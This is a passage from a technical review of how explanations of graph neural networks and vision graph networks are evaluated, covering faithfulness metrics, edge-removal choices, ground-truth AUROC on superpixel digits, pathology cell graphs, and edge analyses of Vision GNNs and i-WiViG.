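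The result also depends on how researchers measure the change in the prediction. Suppose the probability of "6" stays at 0.50 while the other 0.50 moves from "8" to "0". A score based only on the probability of "6" shows no change, but a score based on all the classes shows a large one.

Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score can't be interpreted without knowing the settings used to compute it. Otherwise, a bank that certifies explanations of its loan decisions could choose settings that make those explanations score well. Their follow-up, *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026), finds that most faithfulness scores can fail to detect explanations unrelated to the decision.

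Perfect faithfulness would not be much use either. For ordinary GNNs that give every different graph a different output, Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only perfectly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph, because leaving out any part changes the output at least slightly. A useful explanation has to be smaller than the whole graph, so researchers have to decide how much faithfulness to give up.

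### What does "removing an edge" mean?

The results of even the simplest deletion test can depend on how edges are removed. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero, and the top three explainers changed on five of their six datasets. Di Mauro and colleagues later traced such differences to the distinction, introduced earlier, between deleting an edge and silencing its message.

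Suppose a node averages three incoming messages, 6, 3 and 3, to get 4. Deleting the first two edges lowers the average to 3. Setting their messages to zero instead lowers it to 1, because the network still divides by three.

Deleting an edge and silencing it can even suggest opposite effects. Deleting one of the 3s raises the average to 4.5, so that edge seems to have lowered the value, but silencing the same edge lowers the average to 3, so it seems to have raised the value.

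Di Mauro and colleagues tested how much this matters in trained networks. They used integrated gradients to rank the edges twice, once based on deletion and once based on silencing, then scored both rankings under both kinds of removal. Their score is the area under the curve of the drop in output as they remove the top-ranked half of the edges, so here a larger area means a larger effect. They trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and network design.

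In all nine combinations that used GIN, a GNN that adds up its messages, the outputs under the two kinds of removal agreed to within 0.00001, as the proof predicts. In 10 of the 11 usable combinations that used the other designs, GCN and GATv2 (an attention network), the comparison between the two rankings depended on the kind of removal. In nine of those 10, each ranking won when the test matched the way that ranking was built.

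A benchmark that silences messages may therefore favor explainers that do the same over explainers that delete edges. Other settings also affected the results. In the one combination where the effect had been missing, it appeared when Di Mauro and colleagues measured the probability instead of the raw class score. It appeared in all 11 combinations when they removed both directions of each edge together.

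The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer. Each version performed best under its own kind of removal in only four of the 11 combinations, and restarting the explainer on the same graph often produced a quite different ranking. *NICE* (2026) addresses a related problem by adding noise to the graph instead of masking edges, which keeps the messages at their usual scale during the explainer's search.

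None of Di Mauro and colleagues' nine datasets contains image graphs, so "10 of 11" is not an estimate for superpixel digits. The proof still applies, because it depends on how the network combines messages and not on what the nodes represent. Silencing messages and deleting edges will give the same result for a region graph classified by a GIN, but may not for one classified by a GCN or an attention network. For example, if a region averages similar messages from eight neighbours, silencing four of them halves what it receives. Deleting the four edges leaves the average about the same, but gives the region fewer neighbours than it had in training.

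The practical effect on digits could be small, since MNISTbin shows that a classifier may have little need for the edges. Removing whole regions is likely to matter more, and the proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every node stays. Suppose 15 of 75 regions are white ink, the rest are black, and the readout averages their brightness. Deleting 30 black regions raises the average from 0.20 to 0.33, while setting their brightness to zero changes nothing. Background that the classifier ignored could therefore look important just because deleting it changed the average.

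### Scoring explanations by how well they generalise

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a test without removals. They take the explanations from one explainer and train a new GNN with a penalty for being sensitive to nodes outside them. They then test this network on graphs that differ from the training data, for example heavier molecules. The explainer's score is

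(accuracy of the guided network − accuracy of an ordinary network) ÷ accuracy of the ordinary network

If the ordinary network gets 60% of the shifted graphs right and the guided one gets 66%, the score is 10%. The reasoning is that the true cause of a label stays the same when conditions change, while accidental clues don't. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two artificial datasets and two sets of molecules.

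This test can give the wrong result when used to check faithfulness. Suppose a classifier relies only on the speck. A faithful explainer highlights the speck, and a network trained to focus on specks fails on scans from a clean machine. An unfaithful explainer highlights the loop, and its network does well, so the unfaithful explainer gets the higher score. Zhang and colleagues want explanations that identify what causes the label, and they say that fidelity to a model doesn't ensure this. Their score is more useful to a chemist looking for the active part of a drug than to an engineer trying to find out why a classifier fails.

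Generalisation and faithfulness are linked more narrowly when a network selects its own subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly chosen subgraph doesn't protect such a network from changes in the background if the rest of the graph still affects the prediction. Across nine combinations of network and artificial dataset, networks whose subgraphs were more faithful and closer to the true pattern had a smaller performance gap on shifted data. The correlation between the combined measure of these two qualities and the gap was −0.83.

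Azzolin and colleagues also tried this on image graphs, using coloured MNIST digits whose colours change between training and testing. LECI's readout normally pools all the regions, including those outside its explanation. Restricting the readout to the explanation raised LECI's accuracy on the new colours from 26% to 58%, and its faithfulness score, which combines necessity and sufficiency, from 48 to 58. The same change raised GSAT's accuracy only from 25% to 30%, which is within the variation between runs, and left its faithfulness score at 48.

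## Do highlighted parts match what people would point to, and does a match prove anything?

Removal tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows beforehand what the classifier relied on. Many researchers therefore use datasets where they believe they already know the right explanation, called the ground truth, and check whether an explainer finds it. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, describe the usual procedure:

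1. Choose or generate a dataset that marks the correct explanation in every graph.
2. Train a GNN until it classifies new graphs accurately.
3. Run an explainer to give every node or edge an importance score.
4. Measure how closely the scores match the marked explanation.

In artificial datasets, the ground truth is a pattern that the researchers planted, such as a five-node "house" attached to a random graph. On MNIST superpixel graphs, the ground truth is the strokes of the digit. Miao and colleagues, who introduced GSAT, count a superpixel as correct if its pixel values are not zero.

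The most common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen important edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Ties count as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, a random one gets about 0.5, and an exactly reversed one gets 0.

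### The scores on superpixel digits

Miao and colleagues published these results in 2022, and they are still a common point of comparison:

| Method | Match with the ink (AUROC) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.59 | 95.7% |
| PGExplainer | 0.69 | 95.7% |
| GraphMask | 0.73 | 95.7% |
| IB-subgraph | 0.51 | 93.1% |
| DIR | 0.32 | 88.5% |
| GSAT with GIN | 0.83 | 96.2% |
| GSAT with PNA, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 92.4% |

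The first three are post hoc explainers, so their rows show the accuracy of a plain GIN. IB-subgraph is a self-explaining GNN that uses an information bottleneck without GSAT's random sampling. PNA is a GNN that combines several ways of pooling messages.

GSAT's highlights match the ink best by a wide margin. But a network can classify digits well without its highlights matching the ink. IB-subgraph's highlights matched no better than chance, yet it got 93.1% of the digits right. The network whose highlights matched best was almost four percentage points less accurate than GSAT with GIN.

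DIR's AUROC of 0.32 is well below chance, so DIR usually ranked background above ink. Either DIR highlighted the wrong regions or its classifier used the background. AUROC can't distinguish these cases because its calculation doesn't take into account how the classifier reached its answer.

### Finding the ink without the classifier

A program can get a perfect AUROC on these digits without running the classifier. The ground truth is every superpixel that isn't black, so ranking the superpixels by brightness puts all the correct ones first. If an edge counts as correct when both of its regions contain ink, ranking edges by the brightness of their darker region also gives a perfect AUROC.

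The ten-region scan from the laboratory with the dirty glass shows how far this score can differ from faithfulness. Four regions are in the loop of the 6, two are in the upper stroke, one covers the speck and three are blank background. The classifier relies on the loop and the speck. Because the speck isn't black, it counts as ink in the ground truth, along with the six regions of real pen stroke.

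| Highlighted regions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Loop and speck (what the classifier used) | 0.86 |
| Loop and upper stroke | 0.93 |
| Upper stroke only | 0.64 |
| All regions, ranked by brightness | 1.00 |

For the first row, there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct region and one blank region. The five highlighted regions win 15 pairs, and the upper stroke ties in the other six, so the score is (15 + 3) ÷ 21. The second explanation gets a higher score even though it misses the speck and includes two regions that the classifier ignored. An explanation that highlights only those two regions still scores above chance.

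Empty areas cause a bigger problem. The main difference between a 3 and an 8 is that the left side of the 3 is open, so a classifier might tell them apart by checking two empty regions there. If the graph has 20 empty regions, an explanation that highlights exactly those two gets an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than random. The clauses in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* show that some classifiers do use missing ink.

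### An exact explanation can still lose points

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, use the same ground truth for a network that makes the conflict easier to see. Their network splits each class score into contributions from every feature of every node, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. It does this by replacing the usual layers with B-cos transforms. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, the output is

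‖x‖ × |cos|ᴮ × (sign of cos)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, cos is the cosine of the angle between x and w, and B is a setting of at least 1. Take x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). The length of x is 5 and the cosine is 0.6. With B = 1, the output is 3, as in an ordinary linear layer. With B = 2, it is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. Multiplying w by 0.6 and then applying it to x also gives 1.8, so for this particular input the layer acts like a linear one with weights (0.6, 0).

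The same holds for a stack of such layers, and for a GNN that sums its messages. The whole network therefore reduces to one list of weights for each input, and a feature's contribution is its weight times its value.

A feature with a value of zero can't contribute to the score, so Groß and colleagues give each superpixel a darkness feature, equal to one minus its brightness, which lets black regions contribute. Their explanations can then show that an empty area counted towards the answer, but every such area is a mistake according to the ground truth. Their example images also show contributions in the corners, which they trace to the position features. These contributions are part of the network's actual calculation, but they also lower its AUROC.

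Exact contributions also have limits, because the weights depend on the whole input. In the example above, the second input, 4, has a weight of 0, so it contributes nothing. But changing it to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because x then points in the same direction as w. Removing a region that contributes nothing could therefore still change the output in a removal test.

### When comparing with ground truth goes wrong

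Faber and colleagues describe the general problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they share the doubts about removal tests described earlier and prefer artificial datasets with a known answer, but only if those datasets avoid four pitfalls.

A network may have a default output. For example, a network that separates 3s from 8s could output "3" unless it detects ink that closes the left side. The strokes of a 3 would then play no part in that output, and an explainer that correctly left them out would score lower for not matching what people would point to.

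A network may also need only part of the marked pattern. If it can recognise a 6 from the loop alone, a good explainer need not highlight the upper stroke, even though the ground truth includes it.

The third pitfall is that a trivial method may find the ground truth without using the network. Faber and colleagues' examples are highlighting a node's nearest neighbours and personalized PageRank, which ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from a chosen node reaches them. Selecting the bright superpixels is a similarly trivial method for superpixel digits.

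Finally, the network may be inaccurate, or its design may force it to process parts of the graph outside the ground truth. An explainer that correctly reports what such a network does will match the ground truth poorly.

High accuracy on MNIST rules out an inaccurate network, but the other problems remain. A match with the ground truth is good evidence of faithfulness only if the network needed the marked pattern to reach its accuracy and an explainer couldn't have found that pattern without the network. The ink in a digit doesn't meet the second condition, because an explainer can find it from the image alone. It probably doesn't meet the first either, since a network rarely needs every stroke.

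Faber and colleagues built three new datasets, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these pitfalls. None of the explainers they tested did well on all three.

### Attempts to build a better ground truth

Researchers have mostly responded by improving the datasets. In *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) accept the criticisms and offer ShapeGGen, a dataset generator designed to avoid redundant and trivial explanations. When several explanations are valid, they compare the highlighted parts with each one and keep the best score. The score is the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both the explanation and the ground truth divided by the number in either. If the ground truth is the four regions of the loop, and an explainer highlights three of them plus one other region, the index is 3/5, or 0.6.

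Allowing several answers keeps the score from penalizing an explainer for finding one valid answer instead of another, but it doesn't show which one the network used. If the loop and the speck both count as valid, an explainer that highlights the loop gets a perfect 1.0 even when the network relied only on the speck.

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested ten explainers on eight GNN designs and six artificial datasets, but they warn that some well-known artificial datasets have design flaws and advise researchers to check for shortcuts. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes how much such comparisons disagree. SubgraphX did best on Agarwal and colleagues' generated data, but gradient methods did best on their three real datasets. In Longa and colleagues' tests, the best explainer changed with the dataset, and some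 worked well on certain GNN designs but failed on others. In another benchmark, GraphFramEx, simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the original artificial datasets.

Fontanesi and colleagues look for the ground truth in real data instead of planting it. They use Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, which starts by giving each node a colour for its type, such as carbon or oxygen. Each round then recolours every node based on its neighbours' colours, so after a few rounds a colour stands for a whole neighbourhood. Standard GNNs can't distinguish neighbourhoods that this procedure colours the same. Fontanesi and colleagues search for colours that separate the classes within some subset of the graphs, and use the corresponding neighbourhoods as the ground truth. They released 15 such datasets of molecules and the code to make over 2,000 more.

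This guarantees that a GNN *can* learn the marked pattern, but not that a particular GNN has learned it, since another pattern may separate the same graphs. The method also assumes a limited set of node types. Superpixels have continuous brightness values and coordinates, so almost every superpixel would start with its own colour, and no neighbourhood would appear in more than one image.

Amara and colleagues instead propose using their retraining method to test the ground truth before grading explainers against it. By that test, the planted houses and grids are a sound ground truth, but it's unclear whether the ink edges in MNISTbin are.

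Amara and colleagues also show that the two kinds of score can disagree badly. On a dataset of graphs with planted houses and cycles, random highlights scored best at preserving the prediction, although they match the ground truth only by chance. The researchers could not tell whether cutting the graphs had made the network's predictions unreliable or whether the network relied on different parts of the graph than people would.

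Better datasets also can't protect against a network trained to produce convincing highlights. Azzolin and colleagues built networks whose highlights closely matched the ground truth but whose predictions also relied on features outside the highlights.

### What pathologists look for in breast tissue

Medical images offer a harder test of plausibility, because experts know what to look for and a brightness threshold won't find it. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2021) uses graphs in which each node is a cell nucleus. Pathologists already know how to recognise and measure nuclei, unlike superpixels.

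Their dataset, BRACS, contains 4,391 images cut from 325 slides of breast tissue. Three pathologists had agreed on a label for each image, and Jaume and colleagues grouped these labels into benign, atypical and malignant. An average image has 1,468 nuclei. A segmentation program finds the nuclei, which become the nodes of a graph, and a ResNet computes each node's features from a square of 72 by 72 pixels around the nucleus, about 18 micrometres wide. The square can include surrounding tissue, so a nucleus may be highlighted partly because of what lies next to it. Edges link each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours, except those more than 12.5 micrometres away.

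A GIN classified these graphs with an F1 score of 74.2%. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms. Jaume and colleagues then compared four explainers and a baseline that picked nuclei at random. One explainer was a version of GNNExplainer that masks nodes instead of edges. GraphGrad-CAM weights each of the network's internal features by its gradient, and GraphGrad-CAM++ is a refinement of it. GraphLRP passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the nodes at each layer.

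There is no ground truth for which nuclei make a tissue sample malignant. Jaume and colleagues instead reasoned that a good explainer should highlight nuclei whose visible properties differ between diagnoses. They scored this as follows:

1. Take the top-ranked nuclei in each image, from the top 5 up to the top 50.
2. Measure properties that belong to five concepts: size, shape, variation in shape, density and chromaticity (colour and texture).
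3. For each pair of diagnoses, compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of measurements, which is the average distance the values in one set would have to move to match the other.
4. Combine the distances for each concept into one separability score.

If the highlighted nuclei have areas of 30, 40 and 50 in benign tissue and 60, 70 and 80 in malignant tissue, the distance between the two groups is 30. The distance would probably be smaller for nuclei picked at random.

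For each pair of diagnoses, three pathologists ranked the five concepts by how useful they were for telling the two apart. Jaume and colleagues then correlated this ranking with the separability scores. The table shows the results summed over the three pairs, so the last column can range from −3 to 3.

| Explainer | Separability, best concept | Separability, average | Agreement with pathologists |
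|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| GraphLRP | 6.07 | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.39 | 3.00 | −0.86 |

GNNExplainer highlighted the nuclei that differed most between diagnoses, mainly in size. GraphGrad-CAM++ agreed most closely with the pathologists. GraphLRP beat random selection on separability but not on agreement with them.

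The agreement figures are weak evidence because each correlation comes from only five concepts, and the highest, 0.59, could easily arise by chance. None of the explainers had a positive correlation for benign against atypical tissue, the hardest pair for the network to tell apart.

Separability has the same weakness as matching ink, because a rule could score well on it without using any information about how the network reached its answer. Suppose the rule highlights the largest nuclei when the network predicts "malignant" and the smallest when it predicts "benign". The highlighted nuclei would differ greatly in size between the two diagnoses, even if the network had classified the images by colour.

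Jaume and colleagues chose these scores partly because they found fidelity unsatisfactory, since methods such as GNNExplainer already optimise for it. They also found that high fidelity doesn't guarantee an explanation pathologists can easily understand. That is a good reason to measure plausibility as well, but separability can't replace a test of faithfulness. The study also doesn't show that nuclei are easier to interpret than pixels, because the researchers illustrated the difference with sample images and computed the scores only for cell graphs.

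### Do explanations help people predict the classifier?

Neither AUROC nor separability measures whether seeing the highlights helps a person understand the classifier. A direct test would be to have people predict the classifier's output, for example whether it will still be "6" after someone erases the speck.

Studies of people using other kinds of explanation show how much the design of such a test matters. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* discusses a study in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen more accurately when they had a model's suggestions and explanations. The study didn't test the suggestions alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. In another study, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice about the way out of a maze, but the task and the explanations were artificial.

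Two studies of payment fraud used the same group of experts and the same task. One found that explanations improved the results, and the other, with a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference.

A study of region graphs would therefore need at least three groups. The first would see only the classifier's answers, the second would also see the highlighted regions, and the third would see the baseline suggested earlier, a pixel network's heat map added up within each of the same regions.

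There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that accurate-looking scores will be enough. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* cites a 2022 proof by Bilodeau and others that, in general, people using certain scores to tell whether a model relies on an accidental clue, such as the speck, can't do better than random guessing. The proof covers methods, including integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the model's output and combine linearly across models.

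## Do the graphs inside vision networks show what the network uses?

The superpixel graphs and cell graphs described so far are built before the classifier runs. Another family of networks builds a graph while running and computes which parts of the image to link. *Vision GNN* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design, usually shortened to ViG. The paper argued for it partly by analogy with the body. A person has a head, an upper body, arms and legs joined together, and a network could recognise the person by analysing the graph of those parts. If the edges did join the parts of objects, people could read the network's reasoning from its graph without a separate explainer.

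### A new graph at every layer

ViG takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches, in 14 rows of 14. A few convolutions turn each patch into a list of features, to which the network adds a code for the patch's position. Each layer then works as follows:

1. Compare the features of all the patches and link each patch to the ones most similar to it, wherever they are in the image.
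2. Subtract the patch's own features from those of each neighbour, and keep the largest difference for every feature.
3. Combine these differences with the patch's own features, then pass the result through a small network that handles each patch separately.

The next layer starts again from step 1 with the new features, so a patch can have different neighbours in every layer. The small version of ViG has 16 layers, and the number of neighbours rises from 9 in the first to 18 in the last. It sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a transformer of about the same size.

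Han and colleagues show two photographs, with the neighbours of a few patches marked, as evidence that the graph is meaningful. The neighbours share a colour or texture in the first layer and tend to belong to the same kind of object by the twelfth, but two photographs are too few to establish how often this happens.

### Do the edges stay on the object?

Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Vision GNNs*, checked this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They used two existing programs to find the patches that contain the labelled object, then measured how ViG's edges relate to that object.

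Their main measure is modularity. Take the share of edges that stay on one side, joining either two object patches or two background patches. Then subtract the share that would do so if the same number of edges were placed at random. Zero means that the edges ignore the border between object and background. If the object covers half the image, and both halves are equally popular as neighbours, a modularity of 0.24 means that 74% of edges stay on their own side, where chance would give 50%. (The formula printed in the paper would give huge negative numbers, so Chaidos and colleagues presumably computed the standard version.)

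They also measured the distance between linked patches, counted in steps along the rows and columns of the grid. They applied ViG's final classification step to the output of every layer to see how the prediction develops. The last column of the table comes from Han and colleagues' description of the network.

| Layers | Distance between linked patches | Modularity | Accuracy | Neighbours taken from the ranked list |
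|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3.5 | 0.236 | 0.8% | every one |
| 3–4 | 3.7 | 0.234 | 1.8% | every one |
| 5–6 | 5.4 | 0.204 | 4.5% | every second |
| 7–8 | 5.8 | 0.186 | 13.3% | every second |
| 9–10 | 6.6 | 0.160 | 28.1% | every third |
| 11–12 | 7.1 | 0.146 | 44.9% | every third |
| 13–14 | 8.2 | 0.119 | 60.0% | every fourth |
| 15–16 | 8.9 | 0.088 | 68.6% | every fourth |

The graph therefore matches the object worst in the layers where the prediction is best. Two patches picked at random from a 14-by-14 grid are about 9.3 steps apart on average, so the last layers link patches almost regardless of position. Linked patches also look less alike in later layers, where their pixel similarity falls from 0.70 to 0.31. Chaidos and colleagues conclude that the network's reasoning doesn't necessarily match human perception, especially in the deeper layers.

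Some of this trend is probably built into the network. ViG ranks the other patches by similarity, but its later layers skip some of the patches in that ranking. The last layer takes every fourth patch, so a patch's 18 neighbours are spread over roughly the 72 most similar patches, more than a third of the image. If a dog covers 40 patches, at least eight of a dog patch's 18 neighbours have to be background, even if the network ranks every dog patch first. The three largest jumps in distance come after layers 4, 8 and 12, exactly where the skipping increases.

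The accuracy column may also understate how much useful information the early layers contain, because training fitted the final classification step only to the output of layer 16. The 68.6% figure is below ViG's normal accuracy, probably because each row averages two layers.

Chaidos and colleagues repeated the measurements on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that classifiers commonly get wrong. Modularity was much lower, starting at 0.095 and ending at 0.030, and accuracy reached only 2.7%. They take this as a sign that the network struggles to separate the object from its background in hard images. But modularity also depends on the size of the object. If the object covers a tenth of the image, modularity can't exceed about 0.18, even if no edge crosses the object's border. In the first two layers, the distances and pixel similarities were almost the same for both collections,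 so the collections may have had similar graphs but objects of different sizes. Comparing modularity between correctly and incorrectly classified images with objects of equal size would show whether it is related to errors independently of object size.

None of these measurements tests faithfulness, because Chaidos and colleagues didn't remove any edges or patches. They measured how well the graph lines up with objects, which is a kind of plausibility. A network could make no use of the edges in a perfectly modular graph, or could depend on edges that run all over the image.

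### A link is not the same as an influence

Chaidos and colleagues nevertheless write that each edge "explicitly reveals which image regions the model considers relevant". The arithmetic in step 2 shows why this is too strong. Suppose a patch has two features with the values (2, 5), and three neighbours:

| Neighbour | Features | Difference from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (2, −4) |
| B | (3, 6) | (1, 1) |
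| C | (1, 4) | (−1, −1) |

The largest differences are 2, from A, and 1, from B. Neither comes from C, so deleting the edge from C would change nothing. The small ViG has 320 features per patch, and most neighbours probably supply at least a few of them, but a drawing of the graph doesn't show how many each neighbour supplies or whether they matter to the prediction.

The network also does much of its processing without using the edges. Each patch keeps a copy of its own features from layer to layer, and step 3 includes processing that involves no neighbours. When Han and colleagues removed this processing from the smallest ViG while keeping computation similar, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 67.0%. Reducing the number of neighbours from 9 to 3 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

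Accuracy doesn't depend much on choosing the edges from the image either. MobileViG, a later network, links each patch to every second patch in its row and column, whatever the photograph shows, and reaches 82.6% on ImageNet. The closest comparison in *GreedyViG* (2024), which picks edges by similarity, reaches 83.1%. A network can therefore classify photographs well with a graph unrelated to the objects in them, and reading object parts into that graph would be a mistake. Because these networks were trained separately, the comparison doesn't prove that a trained ViG could do without its own edges.

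### A node can contain the whole image

The nodes are also harder to interpret than they look. Each layer extends a node's reach by one step, as in any GNN, so with nine neighbours per patch, a node's features can draw on up to about 100 patches after two layers and all 196 after three. By the last layer, a node drawn over a dog's ear may contain information about the grass, the owner and the other dog. Obadic and colleagues found that in the usual Vision GNNs, the receptive fields of two nodes at opposite ends of an image overlap heavily after a single layer of graph processing. Highlighting a node therefore doesn't mark all the pixels that contribute to its features, as was also true of the squares that stored ResNet features.

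Researchers have measured this mixing most directly in vision transformers. A transformer lets every patch exchange information with every other, so *ViG-LRGC* (2025) describes it as a network with a fully connected graph.

*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) examines mixing within a single object. If the features at a bird's head mostly describe the head, they should predict the colour of its beak much better than the features at its wing do. Aniraj and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of each part and measured this advantage on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1. With DINOv3, a widely used pretrained transformer, the right part had an advantage of only 0.019 over the wrong ones. When they ran the transformer on each part separately, so that no mixing could occur, the advantage rose to 0.070.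 For photographs of faces, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. The separate runs are a necessary baseline because a bird's wing gives some real information about its head, as their colours often go together.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested classifiers that explain each decision by assigning evidence to parts of the image. They painted over a part with a plain average colour and measured how much evidence the classifier still assigned to it. On bird photographs, five such classifiers still assigned the hidden part between 66% and 86% of its original evidence. Most of the evidence they assigned to a wing or a beak must therefore have come from elsewhere in the image.

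In a second test, Tomczyk and colleagues had each classifier process its highlighted regions separately. ProtoViT's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, and PDiscoFormer's from 88.8% to 55.9%. These drops overstate the problem, because isolated regions are off-distribution for networks trained on whole images. After the researchers retrained the last layers on isolated regions, PDiscoFormer recovered to 85.1%, so it needed little information from outside its regions. ProtoViT recovered only to 15.4%. Its regions cover just 16% of the image on average, so they give it little information.

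### Windows that don't overlap

An obvious remedy is to stop the mixing before it starts. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) does this for ordinary image networks by limiting the receptive field, and looks for a "Goldilocks" range in which a field is large enough to hold a meaningful part and small enough to locate it. Obadic and colleagues applied the same idea to Vision GNNs in i-WiViG, first released in 2025 and substantially revised since. The revised network works like this:

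1. Convolutions reduce an image of 256 by 256 pixels to a fine grid of small patches.
2. The network groups the patches into square blocks and links similar patches within each block. No edge crosses from one block to another.
3. It merges the patches and repeats step 2 with larger blocks, until each window of 32 by 32 pixels has become one node. The image now has 64 nodes.
4. It links each window to its nine nearest neighbours in feature space, gives every edge an attention weight between 0 and 1, and passes messages across the whole image, multiplied by these weights.
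5. It pools the nodes and makes the prediction.

Most Vision GNNs shrink the grid with a filter that is three cells wide and moves two cells at a time, so neighbouring outputs share some pixels. For the merging in step 3, i-WiViG uses a filter that moves by its full width each time, so each node depends only on its own 1,024 pixels when the final graph begins.

The explanation is the set of edges with the highest attention in that final graph. The penalty mentioned earlier, a sparsity loss, pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. On RESISC45, a dataset of aerial photographs in 45 classes, the weights had an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The largest deviation possible with that average is 0.50, so most edges were nearly off or nearly on. GSAT's weights had the same average but a deviation of only 0.10. The sparsity loss did not always produce a sparse graph. On a third dataset,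 used to predict liveability scores for Dutch neighbourhoods from aerial images, the average weight was 0.70, so the network kept most of its edges open.

The restrictions cost little accuracy:

| Network | SUN397 (scenes) | RESISC45 (aerial) | Liveability (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 60% | 91% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | 62% | 93% | 0.38 |
| WiGNet and two versions of ViG | 59–62% | 94–95% | 0.42–0.48 |
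| i-WiViG | 58% | 92% | 0.47 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a network accounts for. WiGNet is an earlier Vision GNN that also keeps its edges within local windows, but its receptive fields overlap.

BagNet is the most informative comparison here because it scores patches of 17 by 17 pixels one at a time, without relating them to one another. It still beats i-WiViG on SUN397 and comes within a point of it on RESISC45, so classifying these scenes evidently doesn't require relating distant parts of the image. Liveability is the only task where i-WiViG's advantage over BagNet suggests that relations between patches could help.

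### Do the highlighted edges matter?

Obadic and colleagues tested the ranking of edges with insertion and deletion curves, where a large insertion area and a small deletion area are good. They compared i-WiViG with GNNExplainer and GSAT, using the same non-overlapping windows for all three:

| Method | SUN397: insertion / deletion | RESISC45: insertion / deletion | Liveability: insertion / deletion |
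|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.73 |
| GSAT | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| i-WiViG | 0.84 / 0.33 | 0.90 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

i-WiViG has the widest gap between the two areas on every dataset. GSAT's ranking was almost useless, since removing its top edges first did about as much damage as removing them last. That fits its narrow range of weights, because edges that all score close to 0.5 are hard to rank. For i-WiViG, the 60% of edges with the lowest attention could be left out with hardly any effect on performance.

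This is evidence that i-WiViG's attention picks out edges that its final graph depends on, which the heat maps and drawings in the earlier Vision GNN papers never established. The comparison with the other methods is less clear, because each row describes a different trained network. The sparsity loss trained i-WiViG to rely on a few edges. GNNExplainer was applied to a network trained without that loss, whose predictions may have depended on many edges, in which case no short list of edges could have scored well. Running GNNExplainer on the i-WiViG network would show whether the attention weights are a better explanation or the network is just easier to explain.

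The areas also come from curves rescaled so that the worst performance is 0 and the best is 1. A network whose accuracy falls from 92% to 88% as it loses its edges can therefore get the same area as one that falls from 92% to 2%. Obadic and colleagues encountered this problem in the earlier version of their paper, which used GSAT's penalty. At one setting on the liveability task, removing edges lowered R² only from 0.47 to about 0.40, and they concluded that the edges did not faithfully explain that network, regardless of the area.

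A more basic limit is that edges were removed only from the final graph. As with edge masks on superpixel digits, this leaves every node's features in place, so the network could still recognise a harbour from the windows that contain ships. Only a test that removes whole windows would show how much the network relies on them.

Obadic and colleagues also compare the methods by eye. For a photograph of a road intersection, i-WiViG highlights links between crosswalks and the road, while the other two methods highlight vegetation and buildings. The paper calls these spurious correlations, and they may well be, but if those networks used the vegetation, highlighting it was faithful.

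### Locality or shape?

To find out whether the separate windows helped, Obadic and colleagues replaced the part of i-WiViG that turns the image into nodes, which they call the encoder, and kept the rest of the design. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better:

| Encoder | Pixels that can influence a node | Overlap | SUN397 | RESISC45 | Liveability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
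| Pyramid ViG | 65,536 (the whole image) | yes | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| WiGNet | 16,384 | yes | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| WiGNet, narrower filters | 4,096 | yes | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| i-WiViG | 1,024 | no | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

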